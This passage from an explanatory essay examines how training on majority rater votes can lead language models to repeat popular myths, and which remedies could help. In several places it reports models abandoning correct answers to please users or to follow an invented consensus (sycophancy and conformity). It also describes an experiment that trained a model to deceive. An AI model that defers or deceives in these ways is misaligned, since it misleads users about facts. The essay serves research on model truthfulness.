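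| Question for the raters | Role that Coyne recommends | What a majority could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | What people like, though designers may overrule it |
| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Evidence of community standards | The standard itself, if the raters are representative |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence of fact | Nothing beyond what the raters know |
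| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | How the model should behave, but not who won |

The last column is an application of Coyne's scheme, not part of it.

### When popularity is the right thing to ask about

For some questions, an answer is correct almost entirely because people accept it. "Nice" once meant foolish and now means pleasant because English speakers came to use it that way. Someone who defends the modern meaning by pointing to what most speakers accept has given the best reason there is. In the formula above, the likelihood ratio is enormous, because people could hardly all use the word this way if it didn't have this meaning.

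Taste is similar, except that it varies between users. If 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer, that settles what most of them like, but the next user may agree with the other 40%.

Jansen takes up Johnson and Blair's distinction between treating majority opinion as a sign that something is correct and using it as part of a procedure for deciding what to do. Their example is a vote in Colorado against legal protection for gay and lesbian people. One can accept that the voters exercised their right to decide without agreeing that their decision was correct. Similarly, a developer could let a representative panel decide whether a model should discuss abortion without claiming that the panel knows the truth about abortion.

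Few pools of raters have that kind of authority, though. Coyne argues that the raters would have to be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by them. The roughly 40 contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers do not meet that standard. Coyne adds that developers can't coherently claim this authority for raters they have screened for agreement with themselves, because the screening removes the independence the authority depends on.

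In practice, a single preference vote often has to serve all these purposes at once. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne thinks a rater given such instructions could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgement, and suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little.

It also extends the majority's authority on style to matters of fact. Suppose that only 40% of raters believe the brain myth, but another 15% vote for the false answer because it reads more warmly. The developer can truthfully report that 55% preferred it. Those votes deserve weight as judgments of warmth, but the trained model may also repeat the myth, even though most raters didn't believe it. Coyne leaves open whether confusion about the raters' role also helps explain sycophancy.

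### Judges who hear what most people think

Everything so far concerns opinions that reach the model through training. Researchers have also tested the literal form of the fallacy, in which a prompt tells a model what most people believe. Much of this work is on AI judges.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines bandwagon bias as a tendency to prefer responses that seem to have majority support. It tests for this with a sentence saying that 90% of people believe one of the two answers is better. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) gives an example from health care. One answer was more detailed and explained how the thymus, an organ of the immune system, changes with age, but the prompt said that 90% favoured the shorter one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the shorter answer. It switched after a second model, trained to look for bias, suggested that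 the majority might have influenced it. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini deferred to the majority, but it may simply have favoured brevity, a possibility the second model also considered.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted statements that falsely attributed wrong answers to the majority. Even DeepSeek R1, the strongest reasoning model in the test, became drastically less accurate on datasets of human preferences. In its written reasoning, it often began with an independent assessment, then considered the supposed consensus and revised its criteria until they favoured the majority's choice. This is the closest behaviour in this literature to the textbook fallacy, but a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its verdict, so the resemblance could be partly superficial.

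Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on the factual datasets in that work, and about as well on the preference datasets. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing models with reasoning on and off. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, judges with reasoning on were 5 to 12 points more consistent, depending on the type of bias. Reasoning seems to make a given model less prone to these biases, but not immune to them.

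This test is less fair on preference data than on factual questions. When a judge is asked which answer people would prefer, a report that 90% of people prefer answer B is close to decisive evidence, and the judge gets the question wrong only because the experimenters made the figure up. On a factual question, the judge can know that the majority is wrong.

The usual test also tells us little about reward models. As *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains, a reward model typically scores each response separately, so a sentence about what people think of "Assistant B" doesn't refer to anything in its input. Five of the nine bias tests the paper takes from an earlier benchmark don't apply to reward models, either for this reason or because they depend on the order of the responses. A researcher could get round this by putting the claim of majority agreement inside the answer.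 The reward model would score "People use only ten per cent of their brains" with and without "As most people agree" in front of it. If the version with the phrase scored higher, and an equally long phrase that didn't mention a majority made no difference, the stated popularity would be raising the score.

### Models among unanimous peers

Other experiments adapt one from the 1950s, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer an easy visual question after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors on about 32% of the trials where the actors were wrong, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). In that paper's version for language models, the model reads that seven earlier participants all chose the same wrong option, then makes its own choice.

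Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more informative tests in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, though on models that are now old. For factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly by itself, then added up to nine earlier speakers who all gave the same wrong answer. The model adopted that answer more often as the number of speakers grew. Adding more speakers made little difference when their answers were chosen at random, so the speakers' agreement mattered, not just their number. Speakers who sounded confident had a larger effect.

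Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found that frontier models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, they asked a model the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers. This can reveal a shift that a single answer would hide. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time without the consensus and 70% of the time with it, most single trials would show no change.

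How much they conform depends heavily on the set-up. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) placed models in simulated social situations and found these rates:

| Model | Conformity rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% |

The least capable model in the set conformed least. Conformity rates ranged from 49% to 99% in scenarios about education, and were above 84% for every model in social and workplace scenarios. The paper suggests that training methods explain the differences better than capability does, but it compared finished models, whose training differs in many ways. The 92% also isn't comparable to Asch's 32%, because going along with colleagues at work may be polite and needn't involve a false belief.

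Conformity can also increase with more rounds of discussion. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), lengthening the earlier discussion from one round to five raised Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 33.9% to 44.4% in one condition and from 62.3% to 69.9% in another.

### Before and after training

Zhu and colleagues compared base models from four families with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions yielded to a stated majority less often in every family. The drop was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and slight for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. If preference training taught models that the majority is right, the tuned versions should have conformed more. However, the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the tuned models had also learned from written examples.

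A lower rate of changed answers can be misleading, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer:

gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model assigns 50% to its own answer and 20% to the suggested wrong one, a gap of 0.92, while the model trained from it assigns them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.55. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the suggestion had the same weight in both. Training that only made models more certain could therefore produce what Zhu and colleagues saw.

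Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 open checkpoints, ranging from base models to finished ones. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt and ranked sources in the same order as the models trained from it, with a professor, for example, having more influence than an unreliable source. However, base models largely kept their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", whereas every trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base did. When the objection named an alternative, most trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones, which suggests compliance more than a change of mind.

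*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) links part of this more directly to preference votes. It tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines and found that agreement with a user's stated stance rose after pretraining in all of them. The sharpest rise, from +19 to +42 on its measure, came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the model learns from preference pairs.

The evidence links preference training to deference towards the user, but not towards a stated majority, and the one direct comparison suggests the opposite. But the main tests by Yao and colleagues attribute claims to individuals, such as a professor or a stranger, so they can't show whether preference training increases deference to a majority. A better test would use the same checkpoints, tell the model that most people accept the wrong answer, and measure how much this sways it at every stage of training.

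Even a clear result from that test would leave the main question open. A model could be unaffected by any majority opinion stated in the prompt and still repeat the ten-per-cent myth, because it learned the myth from votes used in training, which never appear in the prompt.

### When a model should give way

Conformity experiments usually count yielding as a failure, since the experimenters know that the majority is wrong. The model doesn't know this. Suppose it faces a question with two possible answers, and each peer is right 70% of the time. If every peer chooses the other answer, the model's confidence in its own should fall as follows:

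| Confidence at first | After one peer, or seven who copied from one | After seven independent peers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 79% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 73% |

A model that assigns 90% probability to its answer should switch if seven independent peers disagree with it, but not if six of them copied the seventh. The usual prompts don't include information about whether the peers answered independently. If the peers are copies of one language model, as in many multi-agent systems, treating them as independent would be a serious mistake.

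Models do yield more when they are less sure, as they should. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when a user objected, models switched more often if they were uncertain, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the dataset. Much of what looks like sycophancy or conformity may therefore be a reasonable response to doubt.

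The results are still poor overall. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), models lost more correct answers under the influence of others than they gained. To see how this works, let p be the share of questions a model first gets right, R the share of those answers it keeps, and U the share of its wrong answers that it corrects:

accuracy afterwards = p × R + (1 − p) × U

A model that starts with 70% of its answers right, keeps 80% of those and corrects 30% of its wrong ones ends at 65%. To break even, it would have to correct about 47% of the wrong ones. A model that starts with more right answers than wrong ones can lose more by yielding than it can gain, so it needs to be selective about when it yields.

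Models may sometimes yield to a majority for reasons unrelated to evidence. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat the group as a source of knowledge, from normative conformity, in which they want to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that language models also show normative conformity. Only informational conformity can involve an argument from popularity, because a model that goes along with a group to fit in hasn't inferred that the group is right. The same is true of any of Asch's participants who could see the correct answer but gave the group's answer instead.

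### The case for the label and the case against

The behaviour is easiest to call an ad populum fallacy if we consider the whole training process and treat the developer as the arguer. The accurate explanation for why a chatbot says that people use ten per cent of their brains may be "because most raters preferred that answer", which has nearly the form "T, because most people in group G accept T". The habit of citing agreement among raters as a sign of good data also supports this reading, since for factual questions it makes sense only if agreement tends to go with being right.

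The fallacy's name is useful here because it points to Walton's test for an argument from popularity, which is to ask what reason there is to think that this particular majority is likely to be right. Before using votes to teach a model about medicine or tax law, a developer should be able to give a reason other than a high rate of agreement.

The best case against the label is that "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason for belief. "The model repeats the myth because most raters preferred it" gives a cause, and it can be true even if nobody has argued that "the myth is true because most raters preferred it". Training on the raters' votes could lead the model to repeat the myth even if every engineer at the company knew it was false and intended only to make the model more pleasant.

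This objection seems decisive for the reward model and for a trained model that just states the myth. It doesn't apply to a developer who cites votes as proof of accuracy, or to a judge that changes its verdict on a factual question just because a prompt mentions 90% of people. The remedies differ too. A developer can stop drawing a bad inference, but teaching a model that popularity is not proof would do little about a myth it learned from votes. The model could define the ad populum fallacy correctly, find it in other people's arguments, and still say that we use ten per cent of our brains.

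## Ways to keep popular belief apart from truth

Developers can try to keep shared false beliefs out of a model's answers by changing how raters vote, how the votes are pooled, or how the reward is set, or by replacing the human judges. All these remedies need information that a plain vote doesn't contain, and most of them fail where that information is missing.

### Raters who know or can look it up

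The simplest remedy is to ask people who know the subject. If three groups all voted according to their beliefs about the ten-per-cent myth, the reward gaps would be as follows:

| Raters | Votes for the myth | Reward gap, false minus true |
|---|---|---|
| The invented pool | 60% | 0.41 |
| University teachers like those surveyed in Ecuador | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Americans who had taken many neuroscience courses | 14% | −1.82 |

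Hiring university teachers would make the problem worse, so general education is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject. The developer wouldn't have to replace the whole pool, because the true answer would win if people like the neuroscience students cast just over 22% of the votes and the original pool cast the rest.

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone, the researchers found factual errors in assertive answers more than ten times as often as the crowdworkers did. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of expertise, time and motivation, so a developer can't use it to decide which of these to pay for.

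A majority of experts can also be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and they seem to have relied on this when they didn't recognise a piece. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge repeatedly, once for each professional.

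Giving ordinary raters a source is cheaper than hiring experts. In the small test described earlier, annotators who had the source material usually preferred the more correct answer. But the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved most of one trained model's wrong answers even though they could consult the story. A claim about the brain is easier to look up than a detail in a long story, so raters might be able to check many myths in a few minutes.

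Raters should check an answer against a source that the answer did not supply. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist. A rater who trusted the citations would often have been misled.

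### Accuracy and preference as separate labels

A developer can also ask two questions instead of one: which answer is better to read, and which answer is accurate? The reward then has two parts:

reward = preference score + w × accuracy label

The reward is the preference score plus w times the accuracy label, which is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. If the false answer's preference score is 0.41 higher, any w above 0.41 gives the true answer the higher reward. When raters instead cast one vote covering both preference and accuracy, each privately decides how much accuracy counts, and the developer never learns that weight.

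The results from Colombia suggest that the two labels can differ a lot. Automated judges scored the models' written answers for relevance (how directly they addressed the question) and correctness (factual agreement with an expert's answer). Across the 15 models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.46. Qwen2.5 72B scored highest for relevance (0.824 out of 1) but only 0.340 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.792 and 0.451. A rater without legal training might well have preferred Qwen's answers.

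However, if the same raters supply both labels, 60% of them will mark the myth as accurate. The accuracy label has to come from someone who knows the answer or has checked it. Separating the labels makes this more affordable, because a specialist's verdict on the ten-per-cent claim can be reused for every pair of answers whose accuracy depends on it, while ordinary raters still judge tone and clarity.

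### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong and there is no answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large historic city in that state. Those who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. In the data, people who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be outnumbered. Respondents therefore overestimated the vote for "yes", which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

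To show why this should work, the researchers give a simplified model. Suppose that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would say yes if it were not. The voters know both figures but don't know which situation they are in. Someone who votes yes is two-thirds sure of being right and predicts that the share of yes votes will be

(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 67%) = 86%

Someone who votes no is five-sixths sure of being right, and the same calculation gives 71%. The researchers compare this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, and choose the numbers so that the votes and the voters' confidence are identical:

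| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions differ only in the predictions, so no method that relies on votes and confidence alone, including averaging people's probabilities, could get both right.

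The rule is more likely to pick the true answer about the brain when the people who know it also know that they are outnumbered. Suppose the 60% of raters who believe the myth predict that 75% will choose it, and the other 40% know that it is a common myth and predict 70%. The average prediction is 73%, and because only 60% choose the myth, the rule picks the true answer. But suppose the believers predict 65%, while the informed raters assume that most people know better and predict 40%. The average is then 55%, which is below 60%, so the rule picks the myth.

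The theory also requires that more people would believe a claim if it were true than if it were false. If the ten-per-cent claim is so catchy that it would spread equally well whether or not it was true, the predicted and actual shares should be about equal, and the rule cannot determine whether the claim is true.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, which is closer to what people ask chatbots. On most of the general-knowledge items, people had predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. If a majority is wrong about 30% of claims, as in the experiment with 1,200 claims, a rule that made 14% fewer errors would still be wrong about 26% of them.

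A developer could collect the predictions by adding one question to the rating form, but would need several raters for each pair. The rule also makes sense only for the accuracy label. If a minority likes long answers and is larger than people expected, that is no reason to make every answer long.

### Surprise as a training reward

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, turns the same idea into a payment for each respondent. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The rest depends on the answer:

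score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the Philadelphia model, a person who says no scores 0.62 and a person who says yes scores −0.19. This scoring method is a form of peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another instead of against an answer key.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this score to train language models. For each true-or-false question, a small model wrote 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and the training rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. Adding a user's opinion to the question changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy on questions with an added opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

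The method had little effect on these questions for three of the five models tested, although one of those three had been much less sycophantic to begin with. It also cost about eighty times as much as training on labelled examples with made-up user opinions attached, which reduced the figure to 1%. It is unclear why the method works, because rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as rewarding the full score, and the researchers' theory doesn't explain that.

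A more basic problem with popular errors is that the 64 "respondents" are all the same model, so the reward encourages it to report what it already believes. This helps if the model knows the truth about the brain but defers to the user. If all 64 respondents state the myth and predict that the others will too, every answer scores zero and the training changes nothing. The experiment measured deference to the user, and the paper does not claim that the method corrects beliefs the model learned from raters.

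*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different form of peer prediction that can score long written answers. A small language model predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The other participant earns a reward if its answer improved the prediction. In the main experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it on pairs of answers ranked by this score. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

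How well the score tracked accuracy depended on the subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general knowledge questions, where we would expect many popular errors, higher scores went with lower accuracy. In another test, the method penalised deceptive participants when they were a minority but rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller predicting model resisted this better. Answers from raters who honestly believe the same myth also help to predict one another, so the method could plausibly reward a mistaken majority in the same way.

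Other researchers have applied these ideas to language models, with mixed results. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that choosing a single model's surprisingly likely answers raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. But when four models judged 871 code-review items in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, the surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum did about one point worse than a majority vote. A smaller check that included TruthfulQA questions showed the same pattern.

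In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule has no advantage over a majority vote for panels of language models. They argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. However, their result is an average over many questions, and the main version assumes that models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, which is false when the models share a myth. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use peer prediction to reward honest judging, but the model that writes the answers still learns from the judges' majority vote. If the judges share a myth, honest judging still passes it on to that model.

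### Penalties and answer keys

To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a user's false belief, just enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common. A model that already agreed too often before training would continue to do so at the same rate.

It is hard to design a similar penalty for majority deference. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for whichever answer most raters believe. For the brain myth, the gap falls from 0.41 to −0.09, so the true answer gets the higher reward. But if 60% of raters correctly believe some other claim, the same penalty gives the false answer the higher reward by the same margin. Most popular beliefs are probably true, so the penalty would do more harm than good unless the developer could apply it only to the false ones. A developer who could identify those would have little need for a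 penalty.

An answer key avoids this problem because it rewards the truth whether or not it is popular. If the key supplies the accuracy label in the earlier formula, with a weight of 1, the reward gap for the myth becomes 0.41 − 1, or −0.59. With β = 5, a model that initially gave the myth 30% of the time would end up giving it about 2% of the time, compared with 77% if it trained on the votes alone. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, a reward for correct answers made users' opinions less likely to change the model's answers. The rate of such changes fell from 23% to 5%, about as much as it did with the truth serum.

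The difficulty is how much of what people believe can go into a key:

| Popular belief | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | A program with a list of capitals |
| People use only ten per cent of their brains | A program, once somebody has put the claim in a key |
| An undercover police officer has to admit it if asked | A lawyer, for a particular country and date |
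| A familiar but one-sided account of why a war began | Historians, who may disagree |

Errors of the last two kinds are common in law, health, history, politics and personal finance. Answers in these fields often depend on circumstances or on how much weight to give conflicting evidence, which a short answer key can't capture. Keys also go out of date. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned a 2024 constitutional ruling that Manrique and colleagues think was too recent for the models to have learned.

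Even when a test has an answer key, the task may be easier than the one users care about. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the Colombian test, chose the right option on 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions, but its written answers scored only 0.447 out of 1 for correctness. The two scales are not directly comparable, and models that did well on one generally did well on the other. Still, a developer who rewarded only multiple-choice answers could easily overestimate how reliable the model's explanations had become.

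### AI judges and written principles

Developers can replace human raters with a language model, so that training relies on the model's judgments instead of the raters'. This AI judge may have been trained on far more text about a subject, such as the brain, than most raters have read. Developers can also give it written principles. Anthropic did this in 2022 with constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers according to a list of rules. One rule could be to prefer the answer that the evidence supports, even if most people believe otherwise.

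Such a rule can help when the judge can already identify the true answer. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model chose truthful answers more often when the conversation began with a request for them. But a rule can't supply missing knowledge, and a judge that has learned a myth from its training text will favour the myth even when it follows the rule.

Using several judges helps less than we might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, compare pairs of answers whose correct ranking was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

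n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56 even though the models come from different companies. By the same formula, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel more independent and raised the accuracy of its majority vote on those pairs from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

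The same problem appeared on questions of fact in the Colombian test. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. These models are no longer the newest, but the results for stronger judges in Hossain and colleagues' tests give little reason to expect newer models to make more varied mistakes.

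*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

Agreement among models identifies correct answers much better in mathematics than in science. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different families voted on which of 12 candidate solutions to accept. On one set of competition problems, voting raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, the highest possible with those candidates. On graduate science questions, it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, while the highest possible was 53%.

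Liu's explanation is that a hard calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers differ while right ones match. A misconception leads most models that err to the same wrong answer. If four models are all wrong and each independently has a 90% chance of giving the popular wrong answer, all four will give it 66% of the time. With a 20% chance each, that falls to about 0.2%. A yes-or-no question, such as the one about Philadelphia, has only one wrong answer, so agreement among models on such a question is least informative about whether they share a popular misconception.

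Trusted answers can make a panel of models more accurate. Douven (2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*) combined 15 models' forecasts using weights learned from 160 questions with known outcomes. On 94 newer questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any single model or simple average. Hossain and colleagues had less success correcting for shared errors. The corrections needed about 100 trusted labels, and on eight factual datasets none beat a plain majority vote.

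### Who decides what is true

One objection to relying on experts, sources, answer keys or trusted labels is that the person or company who chooses them decides what the model will treat as true. A pool of raters at least includes many people. A small group of experts may share a blind spot or a vested interest, and their mistakes would reach every user of the model.

Some evidence supports this worry. Most areas of law in the Colombian benchmark had a single expert evaluator, and the project did not measure how often experts agreed when labelling questions independently. After several stages of review, one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". All 15 models also missed a question about when the criminal law begins to protect a human life, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to contested doctrine. A model trained on that key would have learned one side of a legal dispute as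 a fact. Fulay and colleagues also found that reward models trained on true and false statements usually leaned left, so training on "truth" may affect more than the facts in the key.

One reply is that training on votes doesn't avoid the decision. If 60% of raters believe the brain myth and the developer trains on their votes, the developer has let that majority decide what the model says about the brain. An answer key at least lets other people see the decision. Someone found the contradictory option in the Colombian benchmark by reading it, and the researchers have marked it for correction. A myth would be much harder to find in hundreds of thousands of anonymous votes.

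A second reply is that the developer can choose a method of checking answers instead of choosing each answer. It could say in advance which kinds of evidence count, have several specialists judge each claim separately, and publish their disagreements. For uncertain questions, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely given current evidence, so that people can answer without claiming to know the final truth. Peer prediction needs no authority at all, but it did worst on general knowledge, where a developer would most like to use it.

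These replies work well for the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains. Brain scans and the effects of injuries show that it is false, so a developer can mark it false without taking a side in a serious dispute. The replies work less well for questions about the causes of a war or an unsettled point of law. For those, the answer key could give credit for describing the disagreement accurately, which specialists on both sides can often check even when they can't agree on who is right. Somebody must still decide which disputes are serious enough to be scored this way, and they might mistake a popular error with enough vocal defenders for a serious dispute.
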